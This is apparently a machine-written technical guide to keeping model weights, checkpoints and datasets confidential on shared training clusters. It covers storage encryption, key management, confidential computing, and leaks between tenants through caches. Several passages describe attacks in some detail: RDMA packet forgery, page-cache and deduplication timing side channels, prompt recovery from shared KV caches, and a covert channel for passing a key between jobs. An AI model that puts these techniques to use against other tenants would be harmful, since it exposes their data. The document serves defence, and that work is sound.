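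Lustre still reveals each file's size, permissions and timestamps, along with the position of any holes (unwritten stretches). An operator who sees 14 TB of new files appear every two hours can guess that they are checkpoints.

Lustre 2.14 encrypted only file contents, and version 2.15 added encryption of file names. But Buisson (2022), in *Lustre Client Encryption*, notes that name encryption is off by default from version 2.15.2, and an administrator has to turn it on with the setting `enable_filename_encryption`. Even then, names in one directory that begin with the same 16 characters look alike when encrypted. The prefix "checkpoint-step-" is 16 characters long, so an operator could tell that files with this prefix belong to one series.

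On the client, the protection is much weaker. The page cache holds plaintext, and while the key is loaded, only ordinary permissions keep other users of that node from reading the files. Running `fscrypt lock` wipes the master key from the kernel and clears cached files that no program is using. It does not wipe the memory those files occupied, and the keys for files that are still open remain in memory. Recent Linux kernel documentation describes hardware-wrapped keys, which protect the master key and the file contents keys even from an attacker who can read kernel memory, but that attacker could still read the plaintext in the page cache.

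Moving a plaintext checkpoint into an encrypted directory can leave the original contents recoverable on the drive, so a run should write its checkpoints to an encrypted directory from the first step. As of 2023, administrators could not back up encrypted files without the key, although developers had a partial prototype (Buisson, 2023, *Lustre Client Encryption*). If a site gives the backup system the key, that system becomes another reader to list in the inventory.

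### How Storage Scale differs

IBM Storage Scale can also encrypt on the client, but it handles keys differently. It gives each file a random file encryption key, encrypts ("wraps") that key with a master key, and stores the wrapped key in the file's metadata. Gerrard and colleagues explain that the master keys come from a separate key server. Each node presents a certificate to the server, receives the master key and keeps it in memory.

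The separate key server lets a site divide responsibility. If somebody else runs it, a storage administrator with root throughout the cluster cannot change its settings. A policy can also wrap a file key with several master keys, so that a node needs all of them to open the file.

Storage Scale's client encryption leaves all metadata readable, including file names. Gerrard and colleagues warn that the encryption does not protect against network snooping, but they also explain that the client encrypts file data before sending it. Judging by the design, file contents are protected on the network, but names and other metadata still need separate protection there.

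The most useful difference is that Storage Scale can replace a master key without rewriting the files' contents. It unwraps each file key with the old master key and wraps it again with the new one, which changes a few bytes per file. Lustre calculates file keys from the master key, so replacing the master key requires reading and rewriting every file. For its 90 checkpoints of 14 TB each, the hypothetical company would have to read about 1.26 PB and write the same amount back.

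### What encryption costs

Early versions of Lustre's encryption lost more speed to memory allocation than to encryption itself. Buisson (2020), in *Lustre Client Encryption*, tested large sequential reads and writes on a 48-core client connected by 100-gigabit InfiniBand to storage with 20 flash drives. Encryption reduced speed by about 10%, while allocating temporary memory pages to hold the encrypted data reduced it by about 30%, even with encryption switched off. The developers then changed how Lustre obtains those pages.

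By 2022, Buisson was reporting much smaller losses, on a 20-core client with the same type of link and 20 flash drives:

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Writes of 1 MB or more | 5–10% |
| Small writes | 15% |
| Reads | Under 10% |
| Creating, checking and deleting files | 5% |

Before the improvement, the same tests showed losses of 30–35% for sequential writes and 20–25% for sequential reads. Buisson works for Whamcloud, which develops Lustre. The tests did not include GPU nodes. A training node may have a link two or four times as fast, and its processor may already be busy preparing data, so a team should repeat the test on its own nodes with the data loader running.

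In Ceph's 2025 object storage benchmark, encrypting traffic inside a twelve-node cluster had a negligible effect on throughput for objects of 1 to 256 MiB. Both configurations encrypted traffic between users and the gateway, so the result covers only the effect of adding internal encryption.

### Protecting files in transit

If the client or the application encrypts a file, its contents are unreadable on the network, but requests and some metadata are still readable, and an attacker might alter them. Drive or server encryption leaves the contents in plaintext as they cross the network.

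Lustre can protect this traffic with Kerberos or with the shared keys that also identify a tenant's nodes. Simms and Filizetti (2016), in *Securing Lustre with Nodemap and Shared Key*, describe four shared-key modes:

| Mode | Protection |
|---|---|
| `skn` | A client needs the key to connect, but later traffic has no protection |
| `ska` | The receiver also detects altered requests |
| `ski` | The receiver also detects altered file data |
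| `skpi` | Lustre also encrypts requests and file data |

Kerberos has corresponding modes, and `krb5p` is the encrypted one. Kerberos also requires each user to have credentials, whereas a shared key identifies only the node. *Lustre & Security* (Buisson, 2019) warns that the encrypted modes have a "large performance impact" but gives no figures. For sensitive files, client-side encryption with `ski` is probably better than with `skpi`, which would encrypt the contents a second time.

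The default lifetime of a shared-key session is over 68 years, so a client could keep a valid session long after the operator withdraws its key. Simms and Filizetti recommend setting a shorter lifetime, and use one day in their example. To see which mode is active, an administrator runs `lctl get_param *.*.srpc_*` on the client and checks both the "rpc flavor" and the "bulk flavor" of every connection.

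RDMA makes protection in transit harder because it gets its speed by bypassing the processor. If Lustre encrypts the traffic first, the processor must once again handle every byte. Some network cards can encrypt RDMA traffic over Ethernet themselves using IPsec, a standard way of protecting internet packets, but IPsec does not work on InfiniBand, which does not use internet packets. RDMA also prevents servers from auditing some accesses, as *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* points out, because a server cannot log a read in which its processor takes no part.

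### Attacks on RDMA and networked drives

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) studied the security of InfiniBand and related RDMA protocols. The researchers found ten weaknesses and built six attacks, according to Taranov's 2021 summary. They forged packets that appeared to come from another machine, reached memory they had no permission to use, and disrupted other users' connections. Their packet-forging tool required administrator rights.

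*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) showed that an ordinary user could forge packets too, if they shared a network card with the victim. An RDMA packet contains the number of its destination connection but not its source connection. The cards tested also let one user set up a connection that imitated another user's, and the receiving card then could not distinguish the two senders. Each packet has a sequence number that should expose packets that don't belong to the connection, but there are only about 16.8 million possible values, and the researchers' tool could try them all in 1.6 seconds.

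The researchers applied this to NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that lets a computer use a drive in another machine as if it were local. An ordinary user could overwrite blocks on the remote drive, bypassing every file permission. The attack worked against both popular implementations, the Linux kernel's and SPDK. With SPDK, the user could also replace the data a victim was reading, but this mostly failed against the Linux version.

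The table shows whether each defence stopped forged requests.

| Attacker | Login when connecting | IPsec |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user on the victim's node | Attack works | Attack works |
| Root on another machine | Attack works | Defence holds |

A login check doesn't stop the attack because it covers the connection and not the individual requests. IPsec doesn't stop a local user because everyone who shares the network card also shares its encryption settings. Giving each node to one tenant prevents local attacks by other tenants, which is another reason to avoid shared nodes. A tenant with root on its own machine could still attempt the attack remotely, so the network must prevent it from using another machine's address.

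The experiments changed stored data but did not copy anyone's files. They did not test Lustre, though the weaknesses affect any software that uses RDMA. File encryption would not have prevented the overwriting. The victim's client would have decrypted the forged block into nonsense without detecting the change, so important files also need signatures.

Progress since 2022 seems to have come mostly from new protocols. Taranov proposed adding the sender's connection number to every packet, authenticating messages in the application, and building encryption into RDMA itself. Adding the number would change the packet format that all existing cards use. Linux has since added support for NVMe over ordinary TCP connections with TLS, the encryption websites use, but this doesn't use RDMA. The Ultra Ethernet specification, which an industry group published in June 2025, defines encryption and authentication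 for a new transport that needs new hardware. Operators of existing InfiniBand systems should assume that the 2022 attack still works unless their supplier can show that it doesn't.

### Direct transfers from storage to GPU

Some clusters use NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage, which moves data directly from a drive or network card into GPU memory without first copying it through the CPU's memory. With client-side encryption, however, the CPU has to decrypt the data before it reaches the GPU, so a direct transfer would deliver encrypted data.

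According to Buisson's 2020 documentation, direct reads and writes of encrypted files fall back to the ordinary path through the page cache. Slides from later that year list direct access as compatible, with extra handling of memory pages. In either case, the client's processor does the decryption. A team can therefore keep the direct path by encrypting on the drive or server and trusting the operator, or give up that path and encrypt on the client so that the operator can't read the files. It could also decrypt on the GPU or in a programmable network card, but then it has to deliver the key to that device safely.

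Losing the direct path is usually acceptable for checkpoints, because a job reads one only when it starts or recovers from a crash. The choice is harder for datasets, because training reads them continuously. A team could leave public web text on the direct path and encrypt only the licensed and personal data.

### Managing the keys

One key per tenant is simple to manage, but anyone who obtains it can read everything the tenant owns. A separate key for each sensitive dataset and each training run limits what any one key exposes. In the hypothetical company, the 25 outside labellers could then have the key to the personal data without being able to open a checkpoint. On Lustre, each key would cover its own directory tree.

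The tenant should run the key server or choose someone other than the storage operator to run it. An operator with access to the keys could read the files, as with drive encryption. Keys should also be random. The `fscrypt` tool can protect a master key with a passphrase, and in Buisson's example it stores the protected key on the Lustre file system. An operator could copy the protected key and try millions of passphrases offline.

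Losing a master key has the same effect as deleting every file it protects. Gerrard and colleagues recommend running the key server on more than one machine and backing up the master keys. The backup needs at least as much protection as the weights, and a restart drill should include restoring a key from the backup.

A site should rotate keys, meaning replace them, on a schedule and whenever someone with access leaves. IBM's *Secure deletion* describes the steps for Storage Scale:

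1. Change the policy so that new files use the new master key.
2. Scan the existing files and rewrap their file keys.
3. Remove the old master key, after confirming that the scan finished.
4. Clear the old key from memory on every node that ever used it.

Removing the old key also makes deleted files unrecoverable if nobody rewrapped their keys. However, rewrapping leaves each file's own key unchanged, so it does not help if a thief has already copied the file keys. After a suspected theft, the company has to encrypt the files again with new file keys, on both Storage Scale and Lustre.

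A certificate identifies the node asking for a key, but not the software the node is running, so an intruder who gains root on the node can still use the certificate. Attestation lets the key server check the software too. When a protected machine starts, its hardware records hashes of the software it loads. The key server sends the machine a random number, and the processor returns the number and the hashes in a report signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The server compares the hashes with a list of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the storage key so that only that machine can decrypt it.

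The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. The list of approved software needs constant maintenance, because every system update changes the hashes, and a version with a known flaw stays trusted until someone removes it from the list. Attestation shows only which software the machine loaded, not whether that software is free of bugs.

### What confidential computing adds

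Client-side encryption leaves plaintext in the compute node's memory, where the node's administrator can read it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the administrator cannot obtain, and a GPU in confidential mode blocks outside access to its own memory. Data travels encrypted between the virtual machine and the GPU. If the key server releases the storage key only after checking the processor and the GPU, the weights can go from disk to GPU without the administrator seeing them in plaintext.

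The slowdown depends heavily on the workload. In 2025, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues reported in *Confidential LLM Inference* that running language models on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs in confidential mode reduced throughput by 4–8%. The loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs, because the GPU then spent a smaller share of its time exchanging data.

Training on several GPUs is much harder, because the GPUs constantly exchange gradients and must encrypt each exchange. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that with four GPUs, each training step took eight times as long on average, and up to 41.6 times as long for the worst model. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware, and NVIDIA advertises nearly the same speed as without encryption. A buyer should ask for a measurement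 on a full training job, since good results for running a model don't reliably predict how fast it will train.

Physical access is a more serious problem when the attacker is the operator. The TEE.fail attack, demonstrated in October 2025, used a device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to extract the keys that Intel's processors use to sign attestation reports. The work also showed that forged reports could undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode. An operator who did this could get a key server to release a key to an unprotected machine. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a remote intruder who has taken over the host, but it needs locked racks and trusted staff to protect against a determined operator with access to the machine room.

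Encryption does not protect files from a program that is authorized to use the key. A training program has to read the weights, so an engineer who can change that program can make it write a plaintext copy somewhere else, even if it runs in a confidential virtual machine. Limiting who can run code with the key therefore matters as much as protecting the key. In the Fireworks breach, the attacker used valid credentials to read Uber's files, so a storage service that decrypts files for authorized users would have decrypted them for the attacker too.

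### Choosing for a 14 TB checkpoint

The hypothetical company trains on 60 nodes of a shared Lustre system that can write 250 GB/s, the maximum in Lablup's cluster. It wants to keep the storage operator from reading its checkpoints. Drive and server encryption cannot do that, so the company has to encrypt them in the client or the application.

Writing 14 TB takes 56 seconds at full speed. If client-side encryption reduces the speed by 10%, the write takes about 62 seconds. Lablup's run saved every two hours and thirteen minutes, and at that interval the six extra seconds would add less than 0.1% to the training time. Even the 35% loss in the older tests would add only about half a minute per save, or 0.4%. The actual delay may be shorter, because each node needs to write only about 4 GB/s, roughly a third of what the link in Buisson's tests could carry.

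Speed is therefore a poor reason to leave checkpoints unencrypted. The company should use Lustre's client-side encryption, with name encryption turned on and a key used only for this run. It should also ask for self-encrypting drives, which have almost no effect on speed and also encrypt the metadata and any files saved outside the encrypted directory. The job that uploads checkpoints to an object store should encrypt them again with a different key before they leave the cluster. An intruder at the cloud provider would then get nothing useful from the copies.

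Client-side encryption does not protect the company's files from a storage operator who also has root on the compute nodes. On many clusters, the same people run the storage and the nodes, and Guo and colleagues warned in 2024 that a site cannot effectively separate those privileges. If the storage team administers every node the company can get, encryption still protects against stolen drives and compromised storage servers, but the company also needs either confidential computing or a contract with an operator it is willing to trust.

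### Testing that the operator cannot read a file

The company and the operator can run this test together in an afternoon. From a compute node, the company writes one file to the encrypted directory and another to an ordinary directory. Both files contain the same unusual sentence, repeated many times, and everyone has permission to read them. The company then makes sure the node has sent all the data to the servers.

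The operator mounts the file system on an administrative client that does not have the key. The ordinary file should open, but trying to open the encrypted file should fail with the error "Required key not available" (ENOKEY). If name encryption is on, the encrypted file's name should look like random characters.

Next, the operator searches the raw storage for the sentence, including the metadata servers, where Lustre can keep small files. The search should find the sentence only in the ordinary file. If it finds the sentence in neither file, the search does not work and the result is meaningless. Searching network traffic captured while both files are written again should give the same result.

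The operator then looks for the key, which should not be in any home directory, container image, job script or backup that the storage staff can read. None of the storage staff should have an account on the key server.

Finally, the operator tries to open the encrypted file as root on a compute node where a job has the directory unlocked. This will succeed on an ordinary node, so the company should list as a reader of the checkpoint anyone who could open the file this way.

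## Preventing leaks between tenants through caches

Client-side encryption leaves plaintext in the page cache of every node that opens a file. The page cache is one of several caches on a training cluster, each of which stores the results of slow work so that later requests are faster. A cache shared between tenants can return one tenant's content to another, which is an ordinary data breach. It can also create a side channel, a way to infer secret data from an effect such as timing without reading the data, if it returns the right content so quickly that a tenant can tell someone else used it recently.

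Returning the wrong content is a bug that an operator can usually fix without slowing the cache much. Timing leaks are harder to remove because a cache is only useful if cached items arrive faster than uncached ones, and any tenant that shares entries with others can measure the difference.

### The caches on a training cluster

| Cache | What it holds | How a tenant might get another's content | What its speed might reveal |
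|---|---|---|---|
| Page cache | Recently used parts of files, in a node's memory | Root on the node reads what an earlier job left there | Which shared files another user on the node is reading |
| Node-local copies | Dataset shards and container images on a node's own drive | The next job finds the files still readable | Whether an earlier job used the same image |
| Dataset cache, such as Alluxio | Files from an object store, on drives close to the GPUs | The cache ignores which tenant is asking | Which public datasets other tenants use |
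| Shared download directory | Models fetched from sites such as Hugging Face | A user opens a restricted model that only a colleague had permission to download | Whether anyone on the cluster already has a model |
| KV cache | Intermediate results a language model keeps for text it has already processed | The server attaches another tenant's results to a request | Whether someone recently sent the same opening text |

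The KV cache used to exist only in GPU memory. It takes up roughly 1 MB per token, according to *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), so a 5,000-token document needs about 5 GB. To save GPU memory, some systems now move KV caches to ordinary memory or disk and fetch them when a similar request arrives. Someone who has both a stored cache and the model can recover the text from it, so a shared directory of KV caches needs the same permissions as a directory of users' prompts.

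### How a cache returns the wrong file

A cache finds each entry by a key, often the file's path. This is risky when two tenants can use the same path for different files. Under Lustre's nodemap feature, each tenant sees its own directory as the root of the file system, so tenant 1 and tenant 2 can both have a file called /data/shard-0001. Suppose the operator adds a dataset cache that serves both tenants and uses only the path as its key. If tenant 1 reads its shard first, the cache stores that file and returns it when tenant 2 requests its own shard. Nodemap cannot block this because tenant 2's request never reaches the Lustre servers. Tenant 2 sees no error and may train on the wrong data for some time before anyone notices.

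The other common mistake is to check permissions only when the cache first fetches a file. A dataset cache often reads the object store with its own credentials, so the object store cannot identify the tenant that will receive the data. The table shows what happens to one cached file under three designs when tenant 1 has a licence for the dataset until 11:00 and tenant 2 has none.

| Request | Key is the path, permission checked on first fetch | Key is the tenant and path, permission checked on first fetch | Key is the tenant and path, permission checked at every opening |
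|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, tenant 1 opens the file | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10:05, tenant 2 opens the file | Allowed by mistake | Refused | Refused |
| 11:05, tenant 1 opens it again | Allowed by mistake | Allowed by mistake | Refused |

Adding the tenant's identity to the cache key keeps tenant 2 out, because its request finds no entry and triggers a new permission check. However, tenant 1 can still use its own cached entry after its licence expires. The cache must also take the tenant's identity from the authenticated connection, because a tenant could put another tenant's name in the request.

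Linux avoids the first mistake in its page cache by identifying cached data by the file itself instead of its path. Linux checks permissions when a program opens a file, so a program that already has the file open can keep reading it after the owner withdraws access. An operator who revokes a tenant's access should therefore also stop the tenant's running jobs.

Shared download directories have a similar problem. Some publishers let people download a model only after they accept a licence, and the download site checks that they have. Once one researcher has saved the model in a directory that the whole cluster can read, any other user of the cluster can open it without going through that check.

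### Known cases

Dropbox once divided files into 4 MB chunks and identified each by a hash of its contents, which the user's computer calculated. If Dropbox already had a chunk with that hash, the user did not need to upload it. Slides from the 2012 Troopers security conference describe how a modified client could send the hash of a chunk it had never possessed and receive the data.

If a cache returns a file to anyone who supplies its hash, the hash is effectively a password. An attacker can't guess a 256-bit hash, but may easily find one on a training cluster, because teams record file hashes in logs and lists of dataset contents to detect corruption. Halevi, Harnik and colleagues identified this class of attack in *Proofs of ownership in remote storage systems* and proposed requiring a client to prove that it holds the whole file, not just its hash.

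In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, the library its servers used to communicate with a cache of user records. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could remain in a shared connection and go to the next request. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI added a check that each record belongs to the user who asked for it. Adding the user to the cache's keys would not have helped, because the keys were already correct. A dataset cache can make the same check by storing the tenant's name inside each entry and comparing it with the requester's just before sending the file.

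Deduplication, which stores identical data only once, can also apply the wrong permission check. *Information Leak* (Lößer, July 2022) reported that a Linux deduplication call let users read files they were only allowed to write. The call compares parts of two files and reports whether they match, so a user could test guesses about the contents. The flaw affected Btrfs and XFS, two common Linux file systems.

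These cases come from consumer services and general-purpose software. Public reports of the same mistakes in dataset caches on training clusters are hard to find, but a cache that returned the wrong shard might leave little evidence. Operators should therefore test for these mistakes rather than assume they are rare.

### What the page cache reveals

Linux normally keeps a file's contents in memory as 4 KB pages, with one copy shared by everyone on a node. *Page Cache Attacks* (Gruss, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) showed that an ordinary user could use this shared copy to see what other users' programs were reading. The attacker forces a page out of memory, waits, and then asks the operating system whether the page has returned, which would mean that another program has read it.

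Checking whether a page was in the cache with the `mincore` system call took about two microseconds, but evicting a page was slow, so the attacker could make only 6.7 measurements per second. Linux developers restricted `mincore` later that year.

Neela, Juffinger and colleagues (2026), in *Eviction Notice*, found several ways around that restriction. An ordinary user can tell Linux to drop a file's pages from memory, which is much faster than forcing them out with other data. A newer call, `cachestat`, then reported whether a page was back in memory. An attacker using both calls could detect an access within about 0.8 microseconds. Linux developers restricted `cachestat` in February 2025 (CVE-2025-21691), but another call, `preadv2`, still gave the same information when the paper appeared. An attacker can also time a read, which took 0.9 microseconds from memory and 47 from disk on the test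 machine.

Neela and colleagues used these methods to recognize which of about 100 popular websites someone had opened in Firefox. Their best attack scored 90.5% on a measure that combines missed and false detections. Docker's default settings block `cachestat`, but by timing reads, one container detected all five times that another started a command shell. They consider the problem unsolved because many Linux calls behave differently when a page is in memory.

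The attack works only if the attacker runs on the same operating system instance as the victim and, on Linux, has permission to read the targeted file. A competitor therefore cannot use it to monitor a private checkpoint. But if two tenants share a node and a directory of public models, one could learn which model the other has loaded and roughly when. The researchers tested ordinary disk file systems, not Lustre. Giving each node to one tenant prevents the attack regardless of the file system.

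Two cooperating programs can also use the page cache to send messages, by loading some pages and dropping others. Neela and colleagues sent data this way at 37.7 kB per second on their main test machine. At that speed, a malicious program would need about 20 months to send 2 TB of weights, but about two milliseconds to send the 64-byte master key for a Lustre directory. An isolated job that can read a key could therefore pass it to another job on the same node without using the network.

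Other parts of the file system leak activity too. *I Know What You Sync* (2024) describes attacks using `syncfs`, a call that writes all of a file system's pending changes to disk. The call takes longer when other programs have more unsaved data, so an attacker may learn about their writes without permission to read their files.

### What deduplication reveals

*Side Channels in Cloud Services* (Harnik, Pinkas and Shulman-Peleg, 2010) described how deduplication across users can expose what someone has stored. If a cloud service skips the upload of a file it already has, a user can find out whether someone else has stored a particular file by trying to upload it and watching how much data leaves their computer.

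The attack can also reveal the unknown part of a document when the rest is predictable. Suppose an attacker knows the text of a form letter but not the four-digit code in it. The attacker can offer all 10,000 possible letters, and the one the service doesn't request contains the right code. Each attempt may add a new file to the service, so the attacker cannot always repeat it.

Harnik and colleagues suggested that the service choose a secret random threshold for each file and skip uploads only after the number of copies reaches it. A single skipped or completed upload then reveals less, but the service transfers more data. Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues (2016) formally studied this trade-off between leakage and efficiency in *Side channels in deduplication*. Pulls (2012) concluded in *(More) Side Channels in Cloud Storage* that services should disable deduplication across users by default.

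File systems can also deduplicate data after it reaches the server. The amount of network traffic then no longer reveals whether the data was already stored, but the time a write takes still can, because adding a reference to existing data is quicker than writing it again. Bacs, Musaev and colleagues demonstrated this in *DUPEFS* (2022) on ZFS and Btrfs, which can compare data in records of 128 KB.

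The researchers tried to detect known files that the attacker had no permission to read. They succeeded 99% of the time for a 22 MB program library and a 1 MB program. For two files of about 200 KB, the rates were 55% and 70%, because the method could not reliably detect the last part of a file when that part did not fill a whole record.

They also extracted an unknown login token from a web server's log, one character at a time. The attacker arranged for the token to appear beside known text, so that only one character in a record was uncertain, and then tested each possible character. Over a local network, this took about 43 minutes per character with a 92% success rate. A 22-character token would take over 15 hours, and if errors are independent, the chance of getting every character right the first time is only about 16%. The attack needs a program that repeatedly writes the secret next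 to text the attacker controls, which is common in web logs but doesn't happen with checkpoints.

### Whether this could expose a known model or dataset

None of these deduplication experiments used model weights, but the method should work on any large file that the attacker can copy exactly. Public models are well suited to it because everyone downloads identical files. A 2 TB model fills about 15 million records of 128 KB, and an attacker could test a small part of it. Bacs and colleagues needed only about 1 MB for a 99% success rate, but they measured on an otherwise idle machine. A busy parallel file system would add noise.

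A tenant might use this to learn which open model a competitor is fine-tuning. A publisher might check whether anyone on the cluster has a pirated book collection, and a company whose weights had leaked could look for a copy. Security developer Matthew Garrett, who writes as mjg59, gives the example of police who have an ordinary account on a system and want to show that a particular file is already there. He thinks the leak is unlikely to matter in most real situations.

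A match would show that someone has the file, but not who. It also would not reveal a secret model's weights, because the attacker must already have the data being tested. Small changes to the file also prevent a match. Fine-tuning usually alters weights throughout a model, and inserting even one byte at the start of a file shifts all later data relative to the record boundaries. Finding no match is therefore weak evidence that nobody has the model.

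This leak also requires deduplication to be turned on in the file system, and ZFS leaves it off by default. If tenants encrypt their files on the client with different keys, identical files no longer match. On an unencrypted system, the operator should check whether the file system or the storage hardware beneath it deduplicates data.

### What shared KV caches reveal

The KV-cache entry for each token in a prompt depends only on that token and those before it, so if two prompts start with the same text, a server can process that text once and reuse the results. The response to the second prompt then starts sooner. Someone who sends a guess at another user's prompt can time the first token of the response to see whether the guess was right.

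*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial services for this effect in September and early October 2024. The researchers sent a random prompt of 5,000 tokens from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another. They compared response times for the second prompt with those for completely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each kind. They found caching in eight services, and in seven of them users in different organizations shared a cache.

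Average precision was mostly near 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test. An attacker who counted only the fastest responses as matches would almost always be right but would miss many matches. Accuracy was fairly stable for prompts of 1,000 tokens or more and fell to chance as prompts got shorter. The test therefore works best for checking whether someone has submitted a known long document.

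At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them. OpenAI had been sharing a cache between organizations for a model that converts text into numbers for search, and fixed this before the paper appeared. The same timing measurements had revealed that the model was a decoder-only Transformer, which OpenAI had not published. In this design, each token can use only the tokens before it.

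Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown prompt. An attacker has to identify each token correctly, because one mistake prevents all later matches. Sending a guess also stores it in the cache, so a second attempt may match the attacker's own text.

Wu and colleagues got much better results in a simulated service by observing the order of responses instead of their exact timing. Their test system, based on the open-source server SGLang, gave priority to requests that shared the most text with the cache. If an attacker sends requests with different guesses for the next token, the server tends to answer the right guess first. The attacker can then guess the token after it.

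The researchers tested this with Llama2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on one A100 GPU:

| What the attacker knew beforehand | Target | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed wording around the user's input | The user's input, in full or in part | 99% |
| The user's input | The fixed wording | 98% |
| Neither | The prompt | 95% |

In one case, the attacker needed 60 requests to discover a user's gender, age, weight and height. These success rates depend on conditions that may not hold in a commercial service. The victim's entries must still be in memory when the attacker tests them, and a server that receives more requests deletes old entries sooner. The attacker also needs to know how the server schedules requests.

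These conditions probably explain the difference between the two studies. Gu and colleagues worked over the internet without knowing how requests were scheduled, whereas Wu and colleagues built the service they attacked. A laboratory that runs SGLang with default settings for several projects on one cluster is closer to the second case, so its operator should take the higher rates seriously.

Attacks on shared KV caches expose prompts, not model weights or training files. But prompts can contain patient notes, unpublished code or samples from a private dataset, and the people who send them may not know that they share a cache with others.

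### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | Effect on wrong content | Effect on timing leaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant in the cache key | Prevents confusion between files with the same name | Prevents tests for another tenant's entries | Tenants cannot reuse one another's entries |
| Separate caches | Also limits the damage from some software errors | Also stops one tenant from pushing out another's entries | Some tenants' space stands idle while others run short |
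| Permission check at every opening | Prevents access after revocation | None | An extra request for each file opened |
| Deduplication only within a tenant | Prevents access through another tenant's hash | Prevents tests for another tenant's files | More storage, and sometimes more network traffic |
| Flushing the page cache between tenants | Removes most leftover file contents | Prevents later tenants from seeing what was in use | The next job must read its files from storage again |

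Putting the tenant in the cache key is the best starting point, because it prevents the cache from returning the wrong file and blocks the most direct timing tests. The number of extra reads from slow storage depends on how much data the tenants have in common. If eight tenants each read the same public dataset once through a shared cache, only the first read goes to slow storage, and the other seven (87.5%) come from the cache. With separate entries, all eight go to slow storage. For private datasets, separation adds almost no slow reads, because no other tenant would have used the entries.

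An operator can keep most of the benefit of a shared cache by offering public datasets from a common read-only area and giving each tenant its own cache entries for everything else. A co-tenant could still learn that someone is using a public dataset. If that is commercially sensitive, the tenant should use its own copy.

Gu and colleagues expect that separating KV caches by user would preserve many of the gains from caching, since different users rarely begin with the same long text. Separation preserves less of the gain when an application puts the same instructions before every request. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes a system that shares only text it classifies as harmless. The system reduced the extra delay before the first token by up to 40.58% compared with full separation. Its privacy depends on recognizing sensitive text,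 and a classifier may miss a secret project name that looks ordinary.

The open-source server vLLM has a simpler option, which adds a value called `cache_salt` to the cache key for each request so that requests with different values do not share entries. The operator should set this value based on the tenant's login, because a tenant allowed to choose it could join another tenant's cache.

Separation by account can fail if a company places its own gateway between its customers and the model provider. If the gateway sends different customers' requests through a pooled account, the provider treats those customers as one tenant. The study *KeyPooling*, as summarized by the AI-testing company Promptfoo, found cache reuse between customers in five gateway configurations deliberately set up this way. To prevent such reuse, the gateway has to pass on a separate identity for each customer or turn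 caching off.

Permission checks add little delay when data is stored in large files. If a check takes one millisecond, checking the 2,800 tokenized files from the Apertus project would add about three seconds per node. For a raw dataset of 100 million small images, the checks would add almost 28 hours if one process opened the files in turn. For such datasets, the cache can store each permission for a short time, such as one minute. The operator should tell tenants how long that is, because a user who loses access can keep opening files until the stored permission expires.

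Deduplicating only within each tenant's data loses the savings on files that several tenants store. Encrypting with a different key for each user has the same effect, and *Bandwidth-efficient Storage Services for Mitigating Side Channel Attack* (2017) notes that it substantially increases storage and network use. The loss may be small on a training cluster, because private checkpoints from different companies are unlikely to match.

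Bacs and colleagues tested a different fix for Btrfs that still writes duplicate data to disk, so that duplicate and new data take a similar time to write. The fix kept the space savings from deduplication and slowed duplicate writes by about 6.7%. It reduced the timing difference enough to deter attacks over a network, but not enough to stop a local user. A local user might also detect a duplicate by checking how much free space remains, so the operator should hide that figure or report only the tenant's own quota.

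The boundaries around shared data also have to match the real tenants. Operating systems can deduplicate memory as well as files, and many now do so only within a security domain, a group of programs that trust one another. Costi, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker could sometimes get into the victim's domain, for example when one server handled data from several clients. Deduplication also treats a single service account that stores files for every customer as one tenant.

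Flushing the page cache has little effect on performance when a node passes to a new tenant, who could not have used most of the old contents. If the same tenant returns, the slowdown is greater. On Lablup's cluster, a flush between two sessions would mean repeating the 25-minute load into each node's page cache. The scheduler should therefore flush only when the tenant changes, and it must wait until the old job has ended, because Linux cannot drop pages that a program is still using. Flushing does not wipe the memory or clear files from /dev/shm and local drives.

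For the hypothetical company, the most useful combination is single-tenant nodes, the tenant in every cache key and no deduplication across tenants. None of these should noticeably slow its training, because its checkpoints and licensed data are private. The company should also ask for each node's caches to be flushed before and after it uses the node. It has the most to lose from a shared KV cache once the model is in service, so each of its customers should have a separate one.

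### A two-tenant test

The operator creates two test tenants and repeats these checks for each cache. Every file should contain the name of the tenant that owns it, so that it is obvious when a cache returns the other tenant's data.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Both tenants create a file with the same path, tenant 1 reads its file, then tenant 2 reads its own | Each sees its own name |
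| Tenant 1 reads a private file, then tenant 2 requests it by its full name | The cache refuses |
| Both tenants read a shared file, the owner removes tenant 2's access, and tenant 2 opens it again | The cache refuses within the promised time |
| Tenant 2 supplies only the hash of tenant 1's file | The cache refuses |

Tenant 2 should also try the second test before tenant 1 has read the file. If the cache refuses that request but allows the same request after tenant 1's read, it checks permission only when it fetches the file.

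The timing test can follow the method of Gu and colleagues. Tenant 1 loads a new random item, then tenant 2 requests the same item and records how long the request takes. For comparison, tenant 2 also times requests for random items that nobody has used. The items are long prompts when testing a KV cache, or files that both tenants may read when testing a dataset cache. Each measurement needs a new item, because tenant 2's own request may put the item in the cache. Mixing the two kinds of request in random order prevents a change in network speed from looking like a leak.

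After 250 measurements of each kind, the operator compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test:

D = the largest value, over all times t, of (share of possible hits faster than t − share of known misses faster than t)

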